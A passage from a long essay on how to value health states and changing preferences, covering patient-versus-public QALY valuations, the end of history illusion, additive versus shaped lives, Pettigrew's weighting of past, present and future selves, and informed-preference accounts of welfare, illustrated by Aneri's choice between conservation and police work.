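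The time trade-off measures how much of their remaining life a person would give up to spend the rest of it in normal health. Someone who would give up 18 of her last 120 months to live without a colostomy values a year with one at (120 − 18) ÷ 120, or 0.85 of a healthy year. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) reports a survey that used this method, in which current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84, former patients at 0.64 and the public at 0.63.

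Former patients gave almost the same answers as the general public, even though they had lived both with a colostomy and without one. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients were applying a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them, not accurately remembering how it did. The survey can't establish this, because it compared different people instead of following the same people through the reversal. Patients whose colostomies could be reversed may have had different illnesses, or less time to get used to the bag. Some may also accurately remember being cheerful with a colostomy and still put a high value on what they regained after the reversal.

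### Should patients or the public value health states?

Health services have to choose between these valuations when they decide which treatments to pay for. Many compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as less. Suppose that normal bowel function counts as full health. The choice of valuers then affects two treatments in opposite ways:

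| Source of the values | QALYs from restoring normal function for ten years | QALYs from ten more years of life with a colostomy |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Former patients | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| The public | 3.7 | 6.3 |

If we use current patients' values instead of the public's, reversing a colostomy seems less than half as beneficial, but extending the life of someone who has one seems a third more beneficial. So neither set of values favors patients in both cases.

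The main argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund the service. Members of the public are also deciding what to insure themselves against, since any of them may fall ill. The main argument against is that most of them have never experienced the conditions they are valuing. Kahneman (2008) argued that when we ask sighted people to trade years of life against blindness, "we are measuring fear". But patients' values are limited too, because people who are used to a condition may no longer notice some of what they have lost.

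Most agencies use the public's values but rely on patients to describe their own health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, set out this approach in its 2022 methods manual. Patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Analysts then look up what a sample of the UK public thought a year in that condition was worth. The guidelines of Sweden's pricing agency, however, have preferred values from people who have the condition. Jeong and Cairns found that 32 of 57 bowel cancer studies combined patients' descriptions with the public's values.

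The gap between patients' and the public's values varies by condition. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares how people with this bowel disease and members of the public valued descriptions of it. Patients gave the severe form an average value of 0.73 and the public gave it 0.65, but their averages for the mild form were almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that the gap reverses for pain, and that people who suffer from it value life with it less than other people do. A health service that switched to patients' values would therefore probably give more priority to relieving pain and less to reversing colostomies.

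A gap between how patients and healthy people judge an illness doesn't prove that either group is wrong. *It must be awful for them* discusses the possibility that the two groups judge from different starting points. A healthy person sees a colostomy as a loss, whereas someone who has one may compare it with worse conditions.

### Predicting one's own change

A person might accurately predict how a career would feel given her present preferences, yet fail to predict that those preferences will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a French television show's website. Some participants reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 18-year-olds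 with the reports of 28-year-olds.

At every age, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported over the past ten. This was true of personality (7,519 people), of basic values such as security and success (2,717) and of preferences (7,130). For preferences, the researchers asked about favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies, and about the person's best friend. In a smaller study, 170 people said what they would pay for a concert. Some priced a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, and others priced a concert next week by their favourite band of ten years ago. The first group offered more, which the researchers took to show that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes.

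Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions may be accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by comparing their results with a survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own study, the agreement was 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little, though the comparison involves different people and different tests.

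A statistical objection is harder to answer. As Berreby reports, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that someone can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose that each of my five favourites has a 30% chance of changing in the next decade. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so I should answer "same" five times, although on average I can expect 1.5 changes. I would seem to predict no change, even though I had made no mistake. One follow-up study largely avoids this problem, because its 1,163 participants only had to say how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". Here too, people predicted less change than older people reported.

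The dispute continued in 2019, when Harris and Busseri examined a long-running American survey of life satisfaction that followed the same people over time. They found that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that Harris and Busseri had looked at averages. If one person's satisfaction rises from 4 to 8 and another's falls from 8 to 4, the average stays the same although both have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues measured the size of each person's change, in either direction, and found that the 3,909 people they analysed had changed more than predicted, with the possible exception of those over 75.

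The reply is right about averages, but it doesn't answer Ellenberg. Someone whose satisfaction is 7 now and equally likely to be 5 or 9 in ten years may sensibly predict 7. Her predicted change is then 0, but her actual change will be 2 points up or down. Passing moods would also make the actual changes look larger, because they alter people's ratings from one survey to the next. The evidence therefore shows that people's best guesses about themselves miss much of the change to come, but it is less clear that people are overconfident. In either case, Aneri should consider a range of things she might value as a police officer rather than plan around a single prediction.

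### Adding moments into a life

Suppose we had accurate reports of every moment and no longer needed anyone's predictions or memories. Kahneman and colleagues proposed three conditions for combining such reports:

1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment better never makes the total worse.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after it.

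They proved that the total must then have the form

Total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment. If differences in instant utility are meaningful, a further condition lets us drop v and add up the instant utilities themselves. The order of the moments makes no difference, because the total depends only on how long the person spends at each level.

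Kahneman and colleagues had episodes such as medical procedures in mind, and they applied the rule only where somebody has already decided that experience is what matters. They also warned that a single scale probably can't cover both a baby's experiences and an adult's. If we set these limits aside and apply the rule to whole lives, the following two are equally good:

| | Childhood | Youth | Early adulthood | Middle age | Old age | Total |
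|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising life | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Falling life | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 30 |

The span matters even for someone who simply adds. At the end of early adulthood, the falling life is ahead by 24 to 12.

David Velleman's "Well-Being and Time" (1991) contains a similar pair of lives. One begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and the other begins blissfully and ends in misery. Velleman thinks most people would call the first life better even if the two contained equal sums of momentary well-being.

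A defender of adding can reply that the trend matters only through its effects. People enjoy looking back on hardships they have overcome, and they suffer when they compare a bad present with a better past. When we picture the rising life, we may be imagining an old age worth 12 instead of the 10 in the table, which would bring the total to 32. This reply fits the formula, since Kahneman and colleagues require instant utility to include any effect of earlier or expected events on how a moment feels. But for the same reason, the 10 already includes the pleasure of looking back. Anyone who remembers this and still prefers the rising life must either think that order matters in itself or be making a mistake.

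People in the cold-water experiment gave too much weight to the ending, but this doesn't show that preferring a rising life to a falling one is also a mistake. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, and people stopped preferring it when they saw the two side by side. By contrast, people can prefer the rising life with both totals in front of them, and its total is no lower than the falling life's.

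Velleman rejects the third condition because he thinks that what a period adds to a life can depend on what follows it. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces and finds happiness with somebody else. The other stays, and the couple learn from their troubles and build a happy marriage on them. Velleman thinks that the second life goes better, even if both people feel equally good or bad at each corresponding moment, because later events give the bad years a point which they lack in the first. Giving later years more weight would not capture this difference, since any sum of the form Σ w_t × u_t, where w_t is the weight on year t, gives the two lives the same score whatever weights we choose.

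A defender of adding could say that the second person wanted those years to lead to something, and count the satisfaction of that desire as a benefit. But then the value of an early year depends on events that haven't happened yet, so we can't measure it at the time. *Back to Kahneman* identifies a related difficulty. The additive method requires episodes whose value is fully independent of the others we combine them with, and such episodes may be hard to find.

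*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study of how people value endings. Participants compared patients who all spent their last 30 days in intensive care, some with better pain relief, more control or more support for their families. They shortened the better-treated patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good. Three-quarters gave up some healthy life in at least one comparison, and the median sacrifice for all the improvements together was 8.3 months. Loewenstein and Ubel take this as evidence against valuing a life by adding up its moments, since one better month seemed to be worth more than eight healthy ones.

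That conclusion assumes a limit on how bad a month can be. If a healthy month is worth 1, a month of dying badly −7.3 and a month of dying well 1, then the improvement is worth exactly 8.3, and the participants were adding correctly. To rule this out, we would need to know how bad they imagined the month of dying badly to be.

### What more data would settle

Healthy people's beliefs about illness can be corrected. In one experiment, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded more than they expected. Afterwards, people rated the quality of life of someone with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg higher. But the exercise had no significant effect on how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

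People who already have a condition show the same gap between mood and choice. Colostomy patients report moods similar to other people's, yet in a study by Loewenstein and Ubel's group, the median patient would have given up 18 of her last 120 months of life to be rid of the colostomy. The gap could be explained if patients were hiding their unhappiness, so the group tested for this. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told only half of them that the call came from their clinic. Both halves reported the same life satisfaction. The researchers also prompted dialysis patients at random times for a week to record how they felt, and the patients' moods differed only slightly from healthy people's.

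Another explanation is that patients overestimate how much happier they would be without a colostomy. Researchers could test this by recording patients' moods before and after a reversal and comparing the results with the patients' predictions. Any part of the 18 months that rests on a false prediction is an error. But a patient might predict her moods correctly and still give up some time because she wants to swim or travel without thinking about the bag. Loewenstein and Ubel argue that people reasonably care about such abilities even when they have little effect on mood. If only mood matters, she shouldn't give up any time for a change that won't make her happier, but she may have good reason to if her preferences count too. We can't decide between these views by collecting more records of her mood.

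The disagreement about whole lives is similar. We could remind people of the total happiness in each life and ask again, to find out how many prefer the rising life only because they imagine it with a happier ending. This would not settle the disagreement about the two marriages between Velleman and someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments, because they already agree about how every moment felt.

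## Weighing and comparing a person's different selves

Aneri could know exactly how each job would feel and still not know which to take. Pettigrew proposes that she decide as if for a group of her past, present and future selves. In a 2021 summary, Pettigrew adds that her present self, which has the power to decide, received it from an earlier self and will soon pass it to a later one, so it should not use that power for itself alone.

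### A utility function for the group

For each way things might turn out, we need to know what would happen and what Aneri would value at each time. Call this combination a state, s. The group's utility for an act a in state s is a weighted average:

U_G(a, s) = α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)

U₁ is her utility function at the first time in that state, U₂ her function at the second, and so on. The α's are the weights of her selves at those times. No weight is negative, they add up to 1, and they may differ from one state to another. She should choose the act with the highest value of

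V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U_G(a, s)

This is the usual formula for expected utility, with the group's utilities in place of her own.

Only the selves who exist in a state contribute to its average. Aneri's past and present selves exist whichever job she takes, so they help to judge both. The police officer she might become helps to judge only police work. Under Bykvist's diagonal answer, each later self also judges only the life she leads, but the present self's judgment does not count separately.

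P is Aneri's present confidence. Pettigrew sees no need to average her beliefs at different times, because if she is rational, her present beliefs already take account of her earlier evidence. Her present values don't take account of her values at other times in the same way. If she were choosing for a group of friends, none of them could complain if she used her own best estimate of the facts, but they could if she consulted only her own tastes.

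He averages utilities instead of rankings because rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Suppose two people each have three selves:

| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, option A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First person, option B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person, option A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second person, option B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

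For both people, the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B. A method that used only these rankings would have to give both people the same advice. But the first person's second self barely prefers B, while the second person's second self strongly prefers it, so averaging the utilities favours A for the first person and B for the second. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings violates at least one of three conditions he thought reasonable, but Pettigrew regards the missing information about strength of preference as the more basic problem.

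Pettigrew argues for a weighted average, rather than a median or some other compromise, because a compromise should not be further from the selves' values than it has to be. Suppose one self values gardening at 2 and poetry at 8, and another values gardening at 8 and poetry at 2. If we plot each self as a point on a graph and measure straight-line distances, a compromise that values both activities at 3 is about 5.1 units from each self, while one that values both at 5 is about 4.2 units from each. For any compromise that isn't a weighted average, there is a weighted average closer to every self. The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line, which Pettigrew defends with further conditions, and it doesn't determine which weighted average to use. Adopting one self's values unchanged also meets the requirement, since that is a weighted average in which the other self has no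 weight.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Averaging the selves' utilities outcome by outcome can lead the group to reject something that every self would accept. Suppose Aneri can take a new posting or stay where she is, and her present and later selves both value staying at 0. The posting will involve either patrols or desk work. Her present self values patrols at 3 and desk work at −5, and is 75% confident of patrols. Her later self will swap these values and be 75% confident of desk work. Each self gives the posting an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, so each would take it. But with equal weights, patrols and desk work each have a group utility of (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1, so the group should reject the posting.

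Pettigrew accepts results of this kind because the selves agree only superficially. Each wants the posting only because she expects it to involve work the other would hate.

But the answer changes if we describe the outcome only as "taking the posting". Each self then gives that outcome a utility of 1, so the average is 1 and the group should go. The philosopher Matthias Hild raised this objection to averaging in 2001, and Pettigrew admits that it applies to his own method. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. Further detail then makes no difference to anyone's utilities. In the example, we must distinguish patrols from desk work, so the group should stay. The remedy is principled, but an adviser must foresee what Aneri will come to care about before he can list her options properly.

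### Why the scale matters

We can apply the method to Aneri's original choice using simpler numbers than before, leaving out her past selves and giving her present and later selves equal weight. Her values will not change if she works in conservation.

| | Present self | Later self in that job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police work | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

Conservation wins by 6 to 5.5. If we multiply all of the later officer's utilities by 1.2, her 9 for police work becomes 10.8, its average becomes (2 + 10.8) ÷ 2 = 6.4, and police work wins by 6.4 to 6.

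Aneri's preferences don't determine which of these calculations to use, since the multiplication doesn't change the officer's preferences. We could watch her choices for thirty years without learning whether her 9 should have been a 10.8. Any multiplier above about 1.11 would reverse the advice.

We also need to know where zero lies on her scale. In an ordinary committee this wouldn't matter, because adding 2 to all of one member's utilities raises every option's average by the same amount and doesn't change the winner. But the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so adding 2 to the officer's utilities raises the average for police work to (2 + 11) ÷ 2 = 6.5 and leaves conservation at 6. Pettigrew concludes that we must fix both the zero and the unit whenever a choice affects which selves will exist.

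### Looking for a common scale

One simple way to fix both is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. But on this rule, a person can change her utilities just by imagining something. Suppose lemon ice cream lies halfway between her worst and best outcomes, at 0.5. She then thinks of a worse outcome, as far below the old worst as the best is above it. The new outcome gets 0, the old worst rises to 0.5, and the ice cream rises to 0.75. Pettigrew objects that thinking of something terrible doesn't make her value ice cream more. The rule also assumes that every self cares equally about the difference between its best and worst outcomes, so it can't represent someone who becomes more passionate, or more indifferent, about everything.

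John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by means of empathetic preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person in a particular situation. Aneri might compare being her present self in a conservation job with being her later self in the police. If she can rank all such combinations, and gambles among them, her ranking gives us a single scale for measuring both selves' utilities. To rank them accurately, she must be able to see each situation as the self in it would. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand, and Pettigrew doubts that we can rely on empathy in those cases. Police training might also change Aneri's empathetic preferences along with her other preferences, which would leave us with two rankings and two scales.

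Another approach is to look for fixed points, outcomes that both selves value equally. Jacob Ross proposed this in 2006 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. If we could find two such outcomes, one better than the other, we could use them to align the two selves' utility scales, much as we calibrate thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water.

It is hard to find fixed points for Aneri. Police training presumably won't affect how much she likes chocolate ice cream, but a fully described outcome includes her career as well as her dessert. Once she is an officer, she will value every outcome in which she is an officer more than she does now, and every outcome in which she works in conservation less. The utility of a vaguer description changes too. Suppose chocolate ice cream adds 1 to any outcome, for either self. Before Aneri decides, she thinks the two careers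 equally likely, so "eating chocolate ice cream" has a utility of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5. As an officer she will know which career she has, and the same description will have a utility of 10.

What does stay the same is the difference that the ice cream makes. That could fix the unit, but not the zero.

In Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, Aneri compares how much her valuation of an outcome would change with how much more she now values one outcome than another. She might judge that police training would raise her valuation of police work by the gap between two outcomes that she now values at 8 and 1, which would take it from 2 to 9. She might also judge that training would lower her valuation of conservation by the gap between outcomes that she now values at 7 and 2, which would take it from 6 to 1. The officer's utilities for the two careers are then 9 and 1, and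 any other scale, such as one that multiplies both numbers by 1.2, would contradict her judgments.

This solution fixes the zero and the unit without requiring Aneri to measure the absolute strength of any desire. But it requires her to compare strengths of desire across a change in her values, which a sceptic doubts she can do. It is also unclear when she could make this comparison. Before the change she has never been an officer, and afterwards she must remember how much she used to care. Former colostomy patients gave answers so unlike those of current patients that we should be cautious about relying on such memories. Her answer also has to be fairly precise. If training would raise her valuation of police work by 8.5 instead of 7, its average would be 6.25, and she should join the police.

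### How much weight each self should have

Even with a common scale, we need to weight the two selves. If Aneri's present self has weight α and her later self has weight 1 − α, police work scores 2α + 9(1 − α), or 9 − 7α. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights. Police work therefore scores higher if α is less than 3/7, or about 43%.

Even when every self gets equal weight, the result depends on how we divide a life into selves, so equal weighting is not neutral. In the table, Aneri's whole time as an officer counts as one self. If we instead count a separate self for each year, and she keeps her present values for one more year and then serves for thirty, police work scores (2 + 30 × 9) ÷ 31, or about 8.8. If we also include ten past years in which she had her present values, the score falls to (11 × 2 + 30 × 9) ÷ 41, or about 7.1.

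Pettigrew does not think rationality requires a person to weight all her selves equally. If Aneri had to give a self fifty years away as much weight as her present self, her decisions might seem alien to her, because she would be acting on concerns she doesn't recognise. He thinks rationality places few requirements on the weights, and those he does accept are closer to moral ones, such as a duty to give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit the present self.

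That duty is stronger when the sacrifice was greater. Pettigrew adds that an investment doesn't count as a sacrifice. Blandine studied hard while she wanted to be a musician, and now wants to be a physicist. Her studying was a sacrifice if she did it to leave her later self free to choose. If she did it so that her later self would make music, it was an investment, and her later self owes her nothing under this principle. Pettigrew draws the distinction to stop people from creating obligations by doing unrequested favours. But the distinction has an odd result: an earlier self who worked single-mindedly towards a goal may have a weaker claim on her later self than one who only wanted to keep her options open.

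For future selves, he draws on Parfit's view that we may care less about a later self if our psychological connection to her is weaker. Two selves are closely connected if they share many memories, beliefs and character traits. Connections usually weaken with time, so this view could explain why people prefer to have good things sooner. The risk of dying first explains only a little of that preference. Suppose someone prefers one block of chocolate today to two blocks next week, and would enjoy two exactly twice as much as one. If the risk of death were her only reason, she would have to think she had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week.

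Pettigrew also counts shared values as a connection between selves. The more police training would change what Aneri cares about, the less weight she might give to the officer she would become. This helps address his earlier objection that she shouldn't give up her values whenever new ones would bring slightly more satisfaction. The weighting also favours whatever values she already has.

### Exploitation and unstable plans

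In 2018 Arif Ahmed argued that discounting by psychological connection is irrational. Much of what is in someone's mind now will be gone within an hour, but what survives for a year will probably survive another hour. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.9 to her self a minute from now, 0.6 to her self an hour from now, 0.2 to her self in a year and a minute, and 0.199 to her self in a year and an hour. Delaying a benefit by 59 minutes then reduces its weight by a third if it is close, but by only half a percent if it is a year away. Like Strotz's impatient planner, she will sometimes plan to wait for a larger benefit and then take a smaller, earlier one when the time comes.

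Someone whose preferences change predictably can lose money and gain nothing. In an example from Pettigrew, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket when you could have had the other one free. In the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, so you pay a little more to swap, and you end up with the ticket you could have had free that morning.

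Ahmed assumed that a person's pattern of discounting should look the same from every date. Pettigrew rejects this because some days affect a person more deeply than others. The day someone's first child is born may connect her more strongly to her self the next day than an uneventful day would. But he concedes that many people's days are much alike, and that such people can be exploited if they discount by connection. He denies that this makes them irrational. As one natural reply, he notes that a person may have no reason to expect anyone to offer her the series of choices that would exploit her.

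That reply is fair when someone has to contrive the offers. But careers involve repeated choices without anyone contriving them, and Pettigrew admits that his own method makes plans unstable in careers too. Suppose Aneri has just begun police training and still has her old values. One post would give her some autonomy and another none. She will always give 70% of the weight to her current self and 30% to the other.

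| | Utility for the trainee | Utility for the later officer | Group utility during training | Group utility years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post with autonomy | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Post without autonomy | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

As a trainee, she should work towards the post with autonomy, even if she has to give something up for it. Years later, she should make a sacrifice to leave it. Her rule is still to give 70% of the weight to her present self, but that weight now goes to a different self. She hasn't miscalculated or learned anything new.

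If she always gave both selves equal weight, the post with autonomy would score 6 and the other 5 at both times, and her plan would be stable. Any other fixed weights would also make her plan stable, but Pettigrew thinks equal weights are the only principled choice if the weights must never change. He has also argued that equal weights can alienate her from her decisions. Without fixed weights, she can still follow Strotz's advice and foresee her change of mind. If she expects to leave the post with autonomy, she may do better to take the other one from the start, although it scores lower during her training.

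### Are the weights preferences too?

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, admires the book but argues that it offers limited practical guidance, because its requirements of rationality leave the weights given to a person's different selves almost entirely open. Her main example is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, a decision he can't reverse if he accepts. He wants to accept now, but in the published book's version of the example, he knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should accept, because he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired one.

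Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. The same argument implies that she should bind herself to buying portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula permits this, but it also permits the opposite. Pettigrew doesn't mean his list of considerations to be complete, so Fernanda can add moral quality to it, but she must then decide how much moral quality matters compared with psychological connection. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical help, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

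Besides moral quality, Fernanda might care which values she has. Pettigrew describes a man, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. This wish is a higher-order preference, one about his own preferences, and it might be a reason to give more weight to a later, more frivolous self whose values he would welcome. Pettigrew rejects a solution that relies on such preferences alone, because they would then override everything else a person values. David Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that the topic deserves more than its three pages, especially as Pettigrew returns to it later. Ahmed (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2020) and Bykvist (*Mind*), whose own work Pettigrew discusses, also reviewed the book.

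Higher-order preferences can change like any others, and so can a person's view of how much her different selves should count. Suppose Aneri now thinks her present self should have 70% of the weight, but as an officer she would give her present self only 30%. She could average the two opinions and give it 50%, but that treats the opinions as equally important, which is another choice of weights. If she instead gives her present opinion 70% of the weight, her present self gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. She could then ask whether 70% is the right weight for that opinion, and so on without end.

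Pettigrew avoids this regress by leaving the decision to the present self, subject to her obligations to the others. In the 2021 summary, he says that she must give her future selves some weight because her choices affect them, though she may give her own values a bit more. He doesn't say how much more. Aneri could give the officer 40% or 49% of the weight, and conservation would win either way, by 6 to 4.8 or by 6 to 5.43. But if the officer's scale should be 1.2 times as large, conservation would win at 40%, by 6 to about 5.5, and police work would win at 49%, by about 6.3 to 6.

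## What a better-informed self would want

Aneri would not have to decide how much weight to give each of her selves if they all agreed about which job was better. Her present self and the officer she might become disagree, but neither knows everything about police work, conservation or herself. Many philosophers who base welfare on preferences count only informed preferences, those a person would have with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. If Aneri's selves all shared the same informed preferences, an adviser could use those and ignore the changes in her actual ones.

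### Whom we inform, and what we ask her

Peter Railton set out an influential account in two 1986 papers, "Facts and Values" and "Moral Realism". On this account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no mistakes in his thinking or his choice of means. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

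Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie rather than choosing what would suit himself. This matters because full information changes what a person needs. A fully informed tourist has no use for a guidebook, but he would want his uninformed self to buy one.

Richard Arneson proposed a related standard in 1990 for a different purpose, which was to give the state a measure of welfare that didn't favour any one view of the good life. As Voorhoeve explains it, a person's welfare is the degree to which the world satisfies the preferences she would have for herself if she deliberated calmly and clearly for as long as would be ideal, with all the pertinent information and no errors. Arneson called the good, on this view, "an empty basket" that each person fills by her own considered judgment.

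Both accounts idealize a person with a particular character. Railton's adviser considers the person's present situation, and Railton holds that facts about what the person is like explain what the adviser would want for him. So neither account guarantees that idealizing Aneri today would give the same answer as idealizing her after ten years in the police.

### Would her informed selves agree?

Someone who expects the same answer could argue as follows.

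1. What is better for a person is what she would prefer with full information and no errors of reasoning.
2. Her present and possible later selves disagree only because they have different information or because some of them reason badly.
3. So with full information and no errors, they would all rank her possible lives in the same way.
4. So it doesn't matter which of them we idealize, and changes in her actual preferences make no difference to what is better for her.

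The second premise is true of derived preference changes, which new information explains. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that information will also reduce disagreement between people. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither exists, their desires might converge somewhat. But this discovery would only take away what each of them wanted, and they might go on to want quite different things. The premise is false of fundamental changes, since by definition new information about means doesn't explain them. Anyone who expects agreement after a fundamental change needs another reason.

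Perhaps each self should also know how her attitudes would change. In the marriage case, this knowledge would change the mind of a woman who wants to marry only if she would still want it afterwards, but not that of a woman who thinks marriage is sacred.

Bykvist therefore thinks that such information resolves a conflict only when the desires involved are conditional on their own persistence, and personal ideals aren't. If Aneri wants self-direction at work only for as long as she would miss it, she could agree with the officer about police work. But if she thinks living by other people's orders is degrading, learning that she would get used to it could make the job look worse.

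Ideal preferences that only tracked what is objectively worthwhile would agree with one another, but they would add nothing to the facts about what is worthwhile. Bykvist points out that they couldn't even break ties, because someone who cares only about what is worthwhile will be indifferent between two equally worthwhile careers.

### Knowing every life from the inside

David Sobel questioned whether anyone could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), he argued that an ideal self who compares lives must know what each is like for the person who leads it. Descriptions may not convey this, so she might have to experience the lives herself. But some lives feel the way they do partly because the person leading them has never known the others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has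 to offer. Someone who had already lived in a modern city could join an Amish community, but she would not learn what life there is like for a person who doesn't know the alternatives.

Perhaps the ideal self could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would produce a single authoritative judge. The ideal self would remember evaluating the same things in conflicting ways, and those memories would not determine how she should evaluate them now.

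In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati argued that what people can appreciate depends on their personality as well as their experience. Aneri would have to find police discipline reassuring to know what it is like for someone who does, and she would have to resent it to know what it is like for someone who resents it. She can't do both at once, and if she remembers doing each, she must have some temperament of her own while she compares them. We might imagine changing her enough to let her appreciate every life, but Rosati asks why Aneri should accept the changed person's verdict about what is good for Aneri.

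These objections are strongest against the demand for complete information about every possible life. Aneri is comparing only two jobs, and she could learn a lot from people who have done them. But if her ideal self learns less than everything, somebody must choose what she learns, and a more vivid experience of one job might determine which she prefers.

### When ideal preferences change

Voorhoeve argues that Arneson's standard faces a problem even if we can find out everyone's ideal preferences, because those can change too. His argument depends on distinguishing a person's limited preferences, which rank situations on the assumption that her values stay the same, from her extended preferences, which also rank the values she might have. If only her limited preferences change, we can still use her extended ones. For example, a hedonist whose taste changes from fish to steak can rank, both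 before and after the change, every combination of meal and taste by the pleasure it would bring.

Voorhoeve thinks a preference standard should count extended preferences because people care about which values they have. Being someone's friend includes being ready to keep one's affection for her alive. A person who didn't care which values he had could not be committed to a friend, a cause or an art.

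His example is Paul, a struggling artist. On a scale from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best, Paul's present life rates 0.8 by his ideal preferences, while life as a successful banker with a banker's values rates only 0.3. Suppose that contact with his friends gradually changes Paul's values, without coercion or deception, and he becomes a successful banker. That life rates 1 by his new ideal preferences.

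If we judge each life by the preferences Paul has while leading it, his welfare has risen from 0.8 to 1. But this ignores the wish he had as an artist to go on caring about art. If we judge both lives by the artist's preferences, his welfare has fallen to 0.3, and we could benefit the banker by turning him back into an artist, although he would think that made him worse off. Voorhoeve also rejects a compromise that weights each set of preferences by how long Paul holds it. If Paul had an artist's preferences for 30 years and has had a banker's for ten, the compromise would imply that evening classes in art appreciation improve his welfare, even if he sees no value in them.

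The first method, unlike the second, also requires comparing utilities across two scales. Paul's rise from 0.8 to 1 is meaningful only if the two scales match. Voorhoeve matches them using the zero-one rule, which Pettigrew rejects. The fall from 0.8 to 0.3 involves only the artist's scale.

Voorhoeve suggests that the state stop measuring welfare by preference satisfaction and instead use a list of goods that people with different values recognise as important, such as health, leisure, wealth, family life, job satisfaction and success in one's main endeavours. The list should include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics object that a common list, with common weights, fails to respect each person's own view of her welfare. He replies that no preference standard can fully respect it either, once extended preferences can change. The reply is fair, but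 we can't use the list to judge whether Paul is better off until somebody supplies the weights, because as a banker he has gained wealth and success but lost values he wanted to keep.

### Changes of preference as evidence

Paul's change of values might instead be a change of opinion. Pettigrew examines an objectivist view on which there is one correct utility function and people are unsure what it is. The utility someone gives to an outcome x is then an average of the values that the candidate functions give it:

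U(x) = Σ P(OU) × OU(x)

For each candidate OU, P(OU) is her confidence that it is the correct one. On this view, a new parent could be literally right when he says that holding the baby taught him the importance of family.

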